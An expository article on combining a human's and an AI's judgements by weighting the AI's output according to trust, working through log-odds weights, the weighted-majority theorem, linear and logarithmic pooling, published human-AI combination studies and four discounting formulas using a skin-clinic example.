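# Combining human and AI judgements by weighting AI outputs according to trust

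## The decision problem, and what trust means in it

When a person and an AI system both judge the same case, their judgements have to be combined into one decision. A trust-weighted rule does this with a formula that scales the AI's influence by a trust level, which is a number or grade for how much the AI's output should count. The problem belongs partly to statistics, which supplies the arithmetic for pooling evidence, and partly to psychology and the study of automation, which examine how people use advice from formulas and machines. It arises wherever institutions have added a model to work that people already did, such as medical diagnosis and the moderation of online content.

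An imaginary skin clinic sees 300 patients with a suspicious mole in one year. Of these, 100 have a melanoma and 200 have nothing serious. A dermatologist examines each patient and records "cancer" or "no cancer". A classifier, which is a program that assigns images to categories, gives its own answer from a photograph of the same mole. The dermatologist catches 75 of the 100 cancers and raises a false alarm on 50 of the 200 harmless moles. The classifier catches 80 and raises 40 false alarms. They agree on 195 patients and disagree on the other 105. The clinic must still either cut the mole out or send the patient home in each of those 105 cases.

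### Three workflows

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three basic ways to get from two judgements to one decision. The most common is assistance, in which the dermatologist looks at the classifier's answer and then decides. Any weighting happens in her head, so nobody sets it and an observer can only infer it from what she does.

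In the second workflow, combination, the dermatologist and the classifier judge separately and a formula merges the results. Astronomers have searched for supernovae this way, merging volunteers' classifications with a neural network's. If the dermatologist sees the classifier's answer before she records her own, the formula receives the classifier's output twice, once directly and once through her.

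The third is delegation, also called deferral. A routing rule sends each case to either the classifier or the dermatologist, and whichever gets the case decides it. Online platforms often moderate content this way. A model catches the plainly prohibited posts, and people judge the ambiguous ones, where cultural context and common sense help.

Delegation can only return an answer that one of the two parties gave. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, distinguish selecting one of two answers from interactions whose output may differ from both. A formula that works on probabilities is of the second kind. If the dermatologist puts the chance of cancer at 30% and the classifier puts it at 80%, the formula may return 60%, which neither proposed. Trust-weighted rules are such formulas, and their main rivals belong to the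 other two workflows. In one, the aim is to give the deciding person a better confidence figure, and in the other, it is to route cases well.

### Meehl and the broken leg

The question of whether to rely on human judgement or a formula is older than AI. In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician's judgement or a statistical rule fitted to past cases makes better predictions from data about a person. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, Meehl made this question central to applied psychology and argued, against many objections, that it was a real problem. His book quotes an objection from Gordon Allport, a psychologist of personality, who held that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Meehl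 mostly favoured the formula but allowed for one kind of exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should disregard the prediction because the formula does not account for broken legs.

Meehl compared a formula with the clinician, whereas a trust-weighted rule uses her judgement as one of its inputs. A decisive fact that the classifier can't observe, like Meehl's broken leg, can therefore affect the decision only through her. Under assistance, she can overrule the classifier because of such a fact, though she can also overrule it on a hunch that she mistakes for one. Under combination, her knowledge reaches the formula, but if she may only record "cancer" or "no cancer", a decisive fact gets the same weight as any of her routine opinions. Delegation handles these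 facts worst, because the routing rule uses what the system can observe and may hand the case to the classifier without anyone having asked her.

### Trust level, trustworthiness and reliance

In ordinary speech, "trust" covers at least three things that a weighting rule has to distinguish. The trust level is the number or grade that a rule or a person assigns to an AI output. Trustworthiness is how reliable the AI actually is on the cases in question, whatever anyone believes about it. Reliance is how far the final decision actually follows the AI, and it can be observed only in behaviour.

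*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of how operators come to use or ignore automatic systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They treat reliance, by contrast, as a behaviour, a distinction they take from an older framework by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. In that framework, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action only if circumstances permit. Other researchers have used "trust" to mean the intention or the action itself, which makes it hard to separate the effect of trust from the effects of workload or self-confidence.

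At the skin clinic, trust level, trustworthiness and reliance can differ widely. Suppose the managers give the classifier a high weight because of the vendor's test results, which come from another hospital with better cameras. If it misses half the cancers in the clinic's own photographs, the trust level is high and the trustworthiness low, which Lee and See call overtrust. Suppose the clinic then repairs its cameras, so that the classifier performs as well as the vendor promised, and lets the dermatologist decide for herself. If she ignores it because she has seen too many bad results, trustworthiness is high and reliance low. A month later, half the staff are ill and she has four minutes per patient. She still thinks little of the classifier but goes along with whatever it returns, so reliance is high and her trust level low. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers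 measure reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) mention that a person may have to rely on a system that she does not trust highly. Lee and See describe the opposite case, in which operators trust the automation and mean to use it but do not have the time to engage it.

A formula closes only part of the gap between trust level and reliance, even though the clinic sets the weight and the formula applies it. A rule that gave the classifier no weight would still end with the classifier's answer for 195 of the 300 patients, because the dermatologist gives the same answer for them. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of reliance. Raees and Papangelis make the same criticism of studies that count how often people and AI agree. To measure reliance more directly, experimenters look at how much people change their answers after seeing the advice.

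Trustworthiness belongs to a system on some class of cases, whereas a trust level can attach to a single output. Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero give an example in *Prior to Trust*. Two people know that a classifier for pictures of wolves has passed its tests. When it labels a Siberian husky a wolf, one of them accepts the label. The other, a dog trainer, recognises the husky and rejects the label, but thinks no worse of the classifier in general, since one error is compatible with the test results. They agree about the system's reliability but assign this output very different trust levels. The trainer has, in effect, a "broken leg" cue, meaning information about this particular case that justifies overriding a generally reliable prediction.

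Petrolo and colleagues call a system trustworthy when the frequency of an output stays within a tolerated distance of the probability that an agent expects. This definition depends too much on the agent's expectations to be used for setting weights. If a clinic expects its classifier to perform poorly, and it does, the classifier meets the definition but still deserves a small weight. The weight should instead depend on how often the classifier is right on patients similar to those being assessed. The similarity matters, as Petrolo and colleagues also insist, because a system can be trustworthy about historical events and untrustworthy about current ones.

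### What a graded trust level adds

Accepting or rejecting an AI output outright allows only two levels of trust. The main advantage of graded trust is that moderately good evidence can decide a close case without overriding a confident judgement. For example, a classifier might flag moles on two patients. The dermatologist puts the chance of cancer at 50% for the first patient and 2% for the second, whose mole she has seen unchanged for ten years. If the clinic accepts the classifier's output, both patients have surgery, and if it rejects the output, the flag affects neither decision. An intermediate weight lets the flag decide the first case without changing the decision in the second.

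A graded trust judgement can also reflect differences in reliability that a yes-or-no judgement cannot, such as those between two classifiers, or between one classifier's results on pale and on dark skin. Lee and See have two terms for how well trust does this. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and specificity is whether it tracks particular functions of a system, or changes over time, rather than reflecting an overall impression. If every output gets a four on a five-point scale, the ratings have no resolution and are no better than plain acceptance. Lee and See mostly discuss reliance as switching automation on or off, to keep the exposition simple, but they note that in practice it is often graded.

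### The quantities behind the rules

A probability *p* can also be written as odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and the logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds. A third of the clinic's patients have cancer, so before anyone has looked at a patient's mole, the probability of cancer is 1/3, the odds are 1 to 2, and the log-odds are ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69. Log-odds are zero when cancer is as likely as not, positive when it is more likely than that, and negative when it is less likely.

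The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence speaks for one answer. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the patient has cancer, divided by the probability of seeing it if she does not. The classifier flags 80% of cancers and 20% of harmless moles, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says to multiply the odds by this ratio:

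odds after the flag = 1/2 × 4 = 2, which is a probability of 2/3.

Counting patients gives the same result, since the classifier flags 120 patients and 80 of them have cancer. On the log-odds scale, the multiplication becomes an addition, −0.69 + 1.39 = 0.69 (the last digit is off because of rounding), and the weights of a trust-weighted rule will follow from this. If a classifier flagged patients with and without cancer equally often, its ratio would be 1, the logarithm would be 0, and a flag would not change the odds.

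Adding up the evidence from two judges also requires their judgements to be conditionally independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, knowing one judgement gives no further information about the other. At the clinic, this would mean that the dermatologist catches 75% of the cancers that the classifier flags (60 of 80) and also 75% of those it misses (15 of 20). If she caught 68 of the 80 and only 7 of the 20, her total would still be 75, but she and the classifier would tend to catch the same easy cancers, and her agreement with it would be weaker evidence than it appears. Conditionally independent judgements can still be correlated across all patients. Under conditional independence, the dermatologist records "cancer" for about 42% of all patients and for 58% of those whom the classifier flags, because both respond to the disease.

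Many classifiers return a probability along with the answer. That probability is calibrated if it matches the frequencies, so that 80 in 100 of the patients assigned an 80% probability of cancer have it. (Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a system's capability.) A program that returned 1/3 for every patient at the clinic would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore define calibration relative to a way of sorting cases into groups, and require the stated probability to equal the average probability of the outcome within each group. The program that always returns 1/3 meets this requirement if all patients are in one group, but if each group contains only a single kind of patient, only the best possible predictor meets it. This partly answers Allport's objection to Meehl. A calibrated 80% describes a group to which the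 patient belongs, and somebody has to choose that group.

The last notion, complementarity, is the standard that a combined decision ought to meet. Ferrario and colleagues define it in the usual way, as the team having a lower loss on a set of cases than both the human and the AI. If loss is the number of errors, the dermatologist's is 75 (25 missed cancers and 50 false alarms) and the classifier's is 60, so the team must make 59 errors or fewer. A team that makes 65 errors improves on the dermatologist, but the clinic would still do better to use the classifier alone. Nobody can check for complementarity when the decision is made, because calculating the losses requires the true answers.

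Whether a combination achieves complementarity also depends on how loss is defined. Suppose the clinic operates only when both judges record "cancer". If the judges are conditionally independent, this rule misses 40 cancers and raises 10 false alarms, for a total of 50 errors, and so achieves complementarity. But if a missed cancer is as bad as five false alarms, the rule's loss is 210, against 175 for the dermatologist and 140 for the classifier, so it does worse than either judge alone.

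## Why the weights are log-odds

Once the dermatologist and the classifier have both judged a mole, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the pair of judgements. If the judgements are conditionally independent, the probability of the pair is the product of two separate probabilities, both for patients with cancer and for those without, so the ratio splits in two as well:

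odds after both judgements = prior odds × human's likelihood ratio × AI's likelihood ratio.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds after both judgements = prior log-odds + human's log-likelihood ratio + AI's log-likelihood ratio.

Suppose a judge is right with probability *p*, whether or not the patient has the disease. This judge says "disease" with probability *p* if the patient has it and 1 − *p* if she does not, so the likelihood ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*) for "disease" and (1 − *p*)/*p* for "no disease". On the log-odds scale, the first answer therefore adds log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and the second subtracts it. This amount is the judge's weight. It is zero for a judge who is right half the time, 1.10 at 75%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%, so going from 90% to 99% adds more weight than going from 50% to 90%. Below 50% the weight is negative, because the judge's answer is evidence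 for the opposite.

For example, suppose that half of a clinic's patients have a certain disease, so the prior log-odds are zero. A clinician who is right 75% of the time says that a patient has it, and an AI that is right 85% of the time says that she does not. The clinician's weight is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.099 and the AI's is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.735. The log-odds that she has the disease are 1.099 − 1.735 = −0.636, which is a probability of 0.35. The AI's answer alone would have put the probability at 0.15. The clinician's answer more than doubles it, but "no disease" is still the better guess.

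### The weighted-majority theorem

The same sum can be read as a weighted vote. Each judge's vote counts as +1 for "disease" or −1 for "no disease" and is multiplied by that judge's weight, and the decision is "disease" if the total is positive. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) showed that no other rule is right more often, assuming that the judges are independent, the two answers are equally likely beforehand, and errors in both directions are equally bad. Under these assumptions, the total is positive exactly when disease is more probable than not. The rule therefore picks the likelier answer for every pattern of votes, and a rule that chose differently for some pattern would be wrong more often on the patients with that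 pattern.

After proving the theorem, Shapley and Grofman learned that researchers in pattern recognition and automata theory already knew the mathematics. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out that the rule is called naive Bayes in machine learning, a method that treats every piece of evidence as independent.

The gain can be substantial when there are several judges. Shapley and Grofman consider a group of five where two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Leaving the decision to one of the best members gives 90% accuracy, a simple majority vote gives 87.7%, and weighted voting gives 92.7%. Under weighted voting, the two best members decide when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when they don't.

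A judge's weight depends only on that judge's accuracy, but the judge's influence also depends on who else is voting. Suppose a group's three members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, which gives them weights of 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The third member outweighs the other two combined and so decides every vote. If the first member improves to 65%, her weight rises to 0.62, and she and the second member can now outvote the third, whose weight has not changed. (Shapley and Grofman print smaller weights because they used base-10 logarithms, despite labelling them base *e*. The base doesn't affect any decision, since it scales all the weights equally.) A clinic can therefore replace its classifier without recalculating the dermatologist's weight, but only if the two judge independently, which they don't when they share evidence.

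The theorem also assumes that the true accuracies are known. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models people who apply the log-odds formula to perceived accuracies, and the guarantee does not extend to that case. The next section discusses how a clinic should discount an AI whose accuracy it knows only roughly.

### Why two fixed weights are not enough

With only two judges, the theorem has a disappointing consequence. If they agree, the weights make no difference, and if they disagree, the heavier judge wins. The combined decision is therefore always the heavier judge's decision. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives the algebra for two judges with accuracies *p*₁ > *p*₂ > 0.5. The rule is right when both are right and when only the better one is, so its accuracy is

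*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) = *p*₁.

In the example, the clinician's opinion never changes a decision, so the combination is right 85% of the time, as often as the AI alone.

This changes if the AI's confidence varies from case to case. Suppose the AI reports only a 60% chance of being right about this patient, perhaps because the image is blurred. Its weight falls to 0.41, and the sum becomes 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69. The probability of disease is then 0.67, so the decision changes to the clinician's answer.

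Case-by-case confidence can raise overall accuracy even if the AI's average performance stays the same. Suppose an AI assesses 700 patients and is right for 95% of the 500 with clear images and 60% of the 200 with blurred ones. It is right 595 times, which is still 85%. The clinician is right 75% of the time on both kinds, or 525 times. A rule with case-specific weights follows the AI on the clear images and the clinician on the blurred ones, so it is right 475 + 150 = 625 times, or 89%. A rule with one fixed weight for the AI would follow it on every image and be right only 595 times.

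A single weight per judge also hides any tendency to err in one direction. Suppose the clinician catches 95% of diseased patients but clears only 55% of healthy ones. With an even prior she is still right 75% of the time, but her two answers differ greatly in strength as evidence. Her "disease" has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.45, or about 2, whereas her "no disease" divides the odds by 11. If the AI says "disease" and she says "no disease", the probability of disease is only 0.34, so she overrules the AI even though it is more accurate overall. The combination is right 87% of the time. This modest improvement requires only a separate weight for each answer.

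### What the costs of errors change

The log-odds sum gives a probability, but the clinic still needs a threshold for treatment. If missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, treatment is worthwhile when 4*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.2. With only the AI's judgement of "no disease", the probability is 0.15, so the clinic would send the patient home. Adding the clinician's judgement of "disease" raises it to 0.35, so the clinic would treat her, even though the clinician's judgement has less weight than the AI's and neither weight has changed.

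Under these costs, the clinic should treat every patient unless both judges clear them. Out of 200 patients, half of them diseased, the AI alone misses 15 and raises 15 false alarms, for a total cost of 75. The combination misses 3.75 on average and raises 36.25 false alarms, for a total cost of 51.25. It makes more errors than the AI alone (40 against 30), but the total cost is lower because fewer of them are misses.

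An uneven prior has the same effect. At the skin clinic described earlier, a third of the patients have cancer, the dermatologist's weight is 1.10 and the classifier's is 1.39. If the classifier's output is "cancer" and she disagrees, the sum is −0.69 + 1.39 − 1.10 = −0.41, which is a probability of 0.40. The clinic should then operate only when both judgements are "cancer". This rule made 50 errors, against the classifier's 60. It did badly when a missed cancer was as bad as five false alarms, because its threshold was wrong for those losses. With the correct threshold of 1/6 and the same weights, the clinic should operate when either judgement is "cancer". This rule misses 5 cancers and raises 80 false alarms, for a loss of 105, against 140 for the classifier and 175 for the dermatologist.

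The clinician can change a decision, however, only if the costs and priors are lopsided enough to make up the difference between the two weights. In the example with the even prior, a miss must cost more than 1.9 times as much as a false alarm (5.67/3, the ratio of the AI's odds to hers). If a miss costs more than 17 times as much, the clinic should treat everybody, whatever the two judges conclude.

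Voting theorists call this adjustment a special majority. Shapley and Grofman note that a group that considers one option more likely or more desirable beforehand should require more than half of the weighted vote to reject it, without changing members' weights. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, derive the required majority from the group's size, its members' ability and its initial bias towards the status quo. A hospital using AI can therefore change how it values missed diagnoses without changing its estimate of the AI's reliability. If it instead raises the AI's weight because the AI is "cautious", it mixes a value judgement into a weight that should measure only evidence.

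### Averaging opinions or adding evidence

Many people would combine probabilities of 75% and 15% by averaging them, which gives 45%. Statisticians call this linear pooling. Its general form is *w* × (human's probability) + (1 − *w*) × (AI's probability), where *w* is between 0 and 1. Logarithmic pooling takes the weighted average of the log-odds instead. With equal weights, it combines 75% and 15% into 42%. When there are more than two possible answers, it raises each judge's probabilities to the power of that judge's weight, multiplies them together for each answer, and rescales the results to add up to one.

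Neither figure matches the 35% from Bayes' rule, because it adds the log-likelihood ratios in full rather than averaging them. The difference is clearest when the judges agree. If both put the probability at 80%, either kind of pooling returns 80%. With an even prior and independent evidence, Bayes' rule returns 94%, since each judge has found separate evidence for the disease. Averaging makes more sense if both have looked at the same evidence, because the second opinion then adds little.

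The two kinds of pooling also treat strong opinions differently. If a dermatologist puts the chance of cancer at 2% and the classifier puts it at 80%, linear pooling with equal weights gives 41%, and logarithmic pooling gives 22%. Bayes' rule gives under 8%. A linear average barely changes if the dermatologist says 0.02% instead of 2%, although the odds are about a hundred times lower. But in a logarithmic pool, a judge who says exactly 0% makes the pooled probability 0% whatever anyone else believes, so a single overconfident output can do great damage.

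*Combining Probability Distributions*, a 1986 review by the statisticians Christian Genest and James Zidek, discusses two axioms that separate linear from logarithmic pooling. One requires that merging categories before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards. Suppose the dermatologist assigns 64% to melanoma, 16% to another skin cancer and 20% to a harmless mole, while the classifier assigns 16%, 64% and 20%. Both put the chance of some cancer at 80%. Linear pooling also gives 80%, whether the clinic merges the two cancers before or after pooling. Logarithmic pooling gives 80% if the clinic merges them before pooling and 76% if it merges them afterwards. When there are at least three possible answers, linear pools are the only formulas that satisfy this axiom and also give an answer zero probability whenever every judge does.

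The other axiom, external Bayesianity, requires that when everybody interprets new evidence in the same way, updating each judge's probability and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Suppose two judges put the probability of disease at 75% and 15%, and a laboratory test then multiplies the odds by 4. A linear pool with equal weights reaches 77% if the clinic pools before the test and 67% if it pools after the test. A logarithmic pool whose weights add up to one reaches 74% either way. A linear pool satisfies this axiom in general only if it gives one judge all the weight, so a clinic that wants to use both judges has to choose between the axioms. External Bayesianity seems more important for a clinic that expects further tests, since the order in which results arrive should not affect a diagnosis.

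The axioms constrain how a pooling formula behaves but don't determine its weights. In *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974), Peter Morris instead treated an expert's opinion as data. The decision maker starts with a prior, works out how likely the expert would be to give this opinion if each answer were true, and applies Bayes' rule. An AI output of "90%" can be treated the same way. If the AI returns that figure for 30% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones, its likelihood ratio is 3, so a clinic with a prior of 50% should move to 75%, not 90%.

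Unlike the axioms, Morris's approach explains why the weights are log-odds. It also requires more information, because with several experts the decision maker has to know how likely each combination of opinions is. Conditional independence reduces this to one table or curve per judge, which a clinic can estimate from past cases.

### Combining a human's label with an AI's probabilities

*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) presents a method for doing this when a person gives only an answer and an AI gives probabilities. It uses no confidence ratings from the person, since people find them difficult and slow to give accurately. The method has three steps.

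First, it estimates the person's confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each label when the truth is each possible class. It might show that she says "dog" for 3% of bears and 95% of dogs. A table for 16 classes has 256 entries, too many to estimate from a few examples. Kerrigan and colleagues therefore start from the assumption that she is about as accurate as the classifier was on its training data, and equally so in every class, and let her actual labels correct this. Second, the method calibrates the classifier by temperature scaling, which uses a single number to make all its probabilities more or less extreme. Third, it multiplies and rescales:

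P(class *j*, given human label *i* and the AI's output) ∝ P(human says *i*, given class *j*) × AI's calibrated probability of *j*.

With two classes, this is the log-odds sum again. The prior does not appear separately because the AI's calibrated probability already includes it. In one of the paper's examples, a person labels a distorted picture of a bear "dog", while the classifier gives "bear" a probability of 0.86, or 0.78 after calibration. Combining this with the person's label lowers the probability to 0.74, so the answer is still "bear".

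Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of images that online workers had labelled. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 small images in ten classes, and ImageNet-16H has images in 16 classes, distorted with four levels of noise. The researchers fitted the combinations on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. The table gives the accuracies for one classifier on each set.

| Images | Classifier | Classifier alone | Human alone | Combined |
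|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-164 | 93.9% | 95.4% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet-16H | VGG-19 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 93.4% |

In both cases, combining the person's judgements with those of a worse classifier removed about a third of the person's errors. As few as ten labelled examples were enough to fit a useful combination.

Two further experiments by Kerrigan and colleagues support the argument about fixed weights. In the first, they discarded the classifier's probabilities and fitted a confusion matrix to its labels, as they did for the person, so the weights varied by answer but not by case. This version did not combine the two effectively on CIFAR-10H, and it needed many labelled examples on ImageNet-16H. In the second, they made the classifier's probabilities more or less extreme without changing its labels, and therefore its accuracy. As the classifier became overconfident, the combination's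 error rate approached the classifier's own, and as it became underconfident, the error rate approached the person's. The combination performed best when the classifier was close to well calibrated.

The "human" in these results is a composite, because each worker labelled only a small share of the pictures and the researchers drew one label at random for each picture. They report similar results when they fitted the method to individual workers. A more serious limitation is that both tasks involve recognising everyday objects, where people and neural networks tend to make different mistakes. When Kerrigan and colleagues replaced the person with a second model, the combination often did no better than the stronger model alone. They suspect the models' errors were too similar.

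### Confidence-weighted regression

If the person does report her confidence, a simpler method can use it. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, fit a logistic regression, which is a standard statistical model that predicts log-odds as a weighted sum. For a choice between options A and B, it has the form

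log-odds of A = β₀ + β_H *x*_H + β_M *x*_M.

Here *x*_H is the person's confidence, with a plus sign if she chose A and a minus sign if she chose B, and *x*_M is the machine's confidence, signed the same way. The regression learns the β coefficients from cases with known answers. Each coefficient comes out as log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the weight in the theorem, if every confidence is set to 1, the judges are independent and the options are equally likely. With real confidence ratings, a judge's influence is the coefficient times the judge's confidence in that case. Adding another judge only requires another term.

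The method simplifies an earlier one by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, whose 2022 paper *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* explicitly models the correlation between human and machine. They found that adding a machine to a person can help more than adding a second person, even if the machine is less accurate.

Yáñez and colleagues wanted to know whether people can still contribute when the machine is better. Their main test was BrainBench, which asks participants to tell the real abstract of a neuroscience paper from a version with altered results. They used 100 pairs, and GPT-4 had written the altered versions. After exclusions, 171 neuroscientists provided 503 answers, each with a confidence rating on a slider. The machines were three sizes of Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. A model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, a measure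 of how improbable a text is according to the model, and its confidence was the size of the difference. The researchers tested the regression on each pair after fitting it to the other 99.

The language models were more accurate than the neuroscientists, but adding a human improved every team of one, two or three models. Pairing a model with a human also worked better than pairing it with another model. When the researchers set all the confidence ratings to 1, teams with a human no longer had a reliable advantage over teams without one, as the theorem predicts for a weaker second judge with a fixed weight.

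The extra information came from the human confidence ratings. In a preprint of the same study, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) divide these ratings into three levels. The experts were right 63.2% of the time when their confidence was low, 66.5% when it was moderate and 81.9% when it was high. These accuracies give weights of 0.54, 0.69 and 1.51, so a confident expert should get nearly three times the weight of an unsure one. Yáñez and colleagues call the ratings calibrated because accuracy rises with confidence. This is a weaker condition than stated probabilities matching observed frequencies, but it can be enough here because the regression estimates how much weight to give each point of confidence.

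Confidence mattered less in their second test, which used the noisy ImageNet-16H pictures and five image classifiers. At the highest noise level, most classifiers were more accurate than people, and adding a person again improved every team of one or two classifiers. But removing the confidence ratings made no detectable difference to the teams that included a person. Yáñez and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers, whose probabilities were almost always high and so were little help in identifying doubtful answers. The theorem allows such a result in teams of three, where two judges with smaller weights can together outvote the one with the largest weight, even if the weights are fixed.

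The BrainBench result is good evidence that weaker humans can add value, but less good evidence of how often they will. The three models belong to one family, and the same 503 human answers appear in every team, so the statistical tests have fewer independent observations than the number of teams suggests. The researchers also chose conditions that kept the gap between humans and models small. They used the GPT-4 pairs because the models' lead was narrower on them, and they didn't use stronger models because a much better teammate may leave nothing for a human to add.

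If both answers are equally likely beforehand and both kinds of error are equally bad, an expert who is right 82% of the time when confident can outweigh an AI only when the AI's own chance of being right is below 82%. If a newer model's chance is above 82% on every question, the neuroscientists could be as well calibrated as before and still never overturn one of its answers.

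## Putting a degree of trust into the rule

The log-odds formula requires the clinic to know how reliable the AI is. A clinic that has doubts can give the AI's output less weight by setting a trust level *t* between 0 (no weight) and 1 (full weight). Several formulas do this, and the same value of *t* can lead to opposite decisions depending on which formula the clinic uses.

Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a certain disease. For one patient, an AI puts the probability of disease at 99%, and a clinician who has not seen this output puts it at 25%. Because the prior is even, each judge's log-odds equal that judge's log-likelihood ratio. Full trust in the AI therefore gives combined log-odds of 4.60 − 1.10 = 3.50, or a probability of 97%. However, the clinic has set its degree of trust in the AI, *t*, at 0.6.

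### Four discounting formulas

The simplest formula multiplies the AI's log-odds by *t*:

human's log-odds + *t* × AI's log-odds = −1.10 + 0.6 × 4.60 = 1.66, or 84%.

Multiplying the AI's log-odds by *t* treats *t* as the share of the AI's stated evidence that is real. This suits an AI that overstates its evidence by a constant factor, and is the same operation as the temperature scaling that Kerrigan and colleagues used to calibrate their classifiers. At *t* = 0.6, an output of 99% counts as 94% and an output of 90% as 79%. If the prior is uneven, the clinic should scale the AI's log-likelihood ratio instead, because scaling the log-odds would discount the prior too.

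Another option is to average the two probabilities:

*t* × AI's probability + (1 − *t*) × human's probability = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.69.

This is the linear pool from the previous section, with *t* as the AI's weight. It is equivalent to choosing at random whose probability to use, with a 60% chance of choosing the AI's. Averaging discounts the clinician's judgement as well as the AI's, which can give odd results. If the AI had returned 50%, which is no evidence when the prior is even, the average would still have raised the clinician's 25% to 40%, while the other three formulas would have left it at 25%.

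The third formula assumes that the AI works as advertised with probability *t* and is otherwise uninformative, perhaps because a camera sometimes slips out of place without anyone noticing. If the AI is working, the probability of disease given its output is 99%. If it isn't, the probability is still the prior of 50%. The output is therefore worth

*t* × 0.99 + (1 − *t*) × 0.5 = 0.794,

or odds of 3.85. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the clinician's odds of 1/3, which gives 1.28, or 56%. The calculation also assumes that a broken AI returns figures like 99% as often as a working one. Otherwise the figure itself would be a clue to whether the AI was broken.

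The fourth formula comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed as a generalisation of probability. It distributes a total "mass" of 1 over the possible answers, but it can also put some of this mass on "disease or no disease", meaning that the source doesn't know. Shafer's method of discounting, as *Analysis and Extension of the Evidential Reasoning Algorithm* (2019) describes it, multiplies the masses by a reliability factor and moves the rest to "unknown". The AI's output becomes

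disease 0.594, no disease 0.006, unknown 0.4.

Dempster's rule then combines this with the clinician's masses of 0.25 for disease and 0.75 for no disease. In the notation of *Evaluating Evidential Reliability In Pattern Recognition Based On Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets* (2024), the rule is

*m*(A) = [sum of *m*₁(B) × *m*₂(C) over all pairs where B and C overlap in exactly A] / (1 − *K*),

where *K* is the total for pairs that contradict each other. "Unknown" contradicts nothing, so disease gets 0.594 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.2485, and no disease gets 0.006 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3045. *K* is 0.447. Dividing both figures by 0.553 gives a 45% probability of disease, so if the clinic treats whenever disease is more likely than not, it now sends the patient home.

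### Why the answers differ

The table compares the formulas on this patient. The last column gives the trust level at which the AI's 99% outweighs the clinician's 25%.

| Formula | Meaning of *t* = 0.6 | Probability of disease | Same, if the AI's output were 100% | *t* needed to outweigh the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | – | 97% | 100% | – |
| Scaled log-odds | 60% of the evidence is real | 84% | 100% | 0.24 |
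| Average | The AI has 60% of the say | 69% | 70% | 0.34 |
| Possibly uninformative AI | The AI has a 60% chance of working | 56% | 57% | 0.51 |
| Shafer's discounting | 40% of the mass becomes "unknown" | 45% | 45% | 0.68 |

"We trust the AI 60%" is therefore not an instruction that anyone can follow until the clinic has named a formula.

The formulas differ most on extreme outputs. Scaling has no cap, so if the AI returned 99.99% instead of 99%, the answer would rise from 84% to almost 99%. The possibly-uninformative formula can multiply the odds by at most (1 + *t*)/(1 − *t*) when the prior is even, which is 4 at *t* = 0.6. Under Shafer's discounting the maximum is 1/(1 − *t*), or 2.5, so no output could have changed the clinician's decision, because her odds are 3 to 1 against disease. The choice of formula matters less for moderate outputs. If the AI had returned 60%, scaling and the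 possibly-uninformative formula would both have given 30%, and Shafer's discounting 28%.

Averaging limits the AI's influence too, but it also limits the clinician's. With an AI output of 99% and *t* = 0.6, the average is at least 59% even if she is certain that the patient is healthy. She could not change the decision even if she had a "broken leg" cue, such as a laboratory result that rules the disease out.

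The last two formulas both describe an AI that may be worthless, and they give the same probability until the clinician's opinion is included. Dempster–Shafer theorists often turn masses into a probability by splitting the unknown mass evenly between the answers (the pignistic transformation), which here gives 0.594 + 0.2 = 0.794, as before. The formulas then differ because the clinician's disagreement is also evidence that the AI isn't working, and they treat that evidence differently. Each final answer is a blend of 97%, which is right if the AI is working, and 25%, which is right if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, her disagreement lowers the chance that the AI is working, and so the weight on the 97%, from 60% to 43%. Under Dempster's rule, that weight falls to 28%, because the unknown mass is compatible with whatever she believes and her disagreement doesn't reduce it, whereas the 50% prior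 used in Bayes' rule partly conflicts with her 25%.

If the AI has a 60% chance of working and its output is otherwise pure noise, the correct probability is 56%, and Shafer's method discounts the AI too heavily. Shafer's method has the advantage of not needing a prior for the cases in which the AI fails, but a clinic that knows how common the disease is gains little from this.

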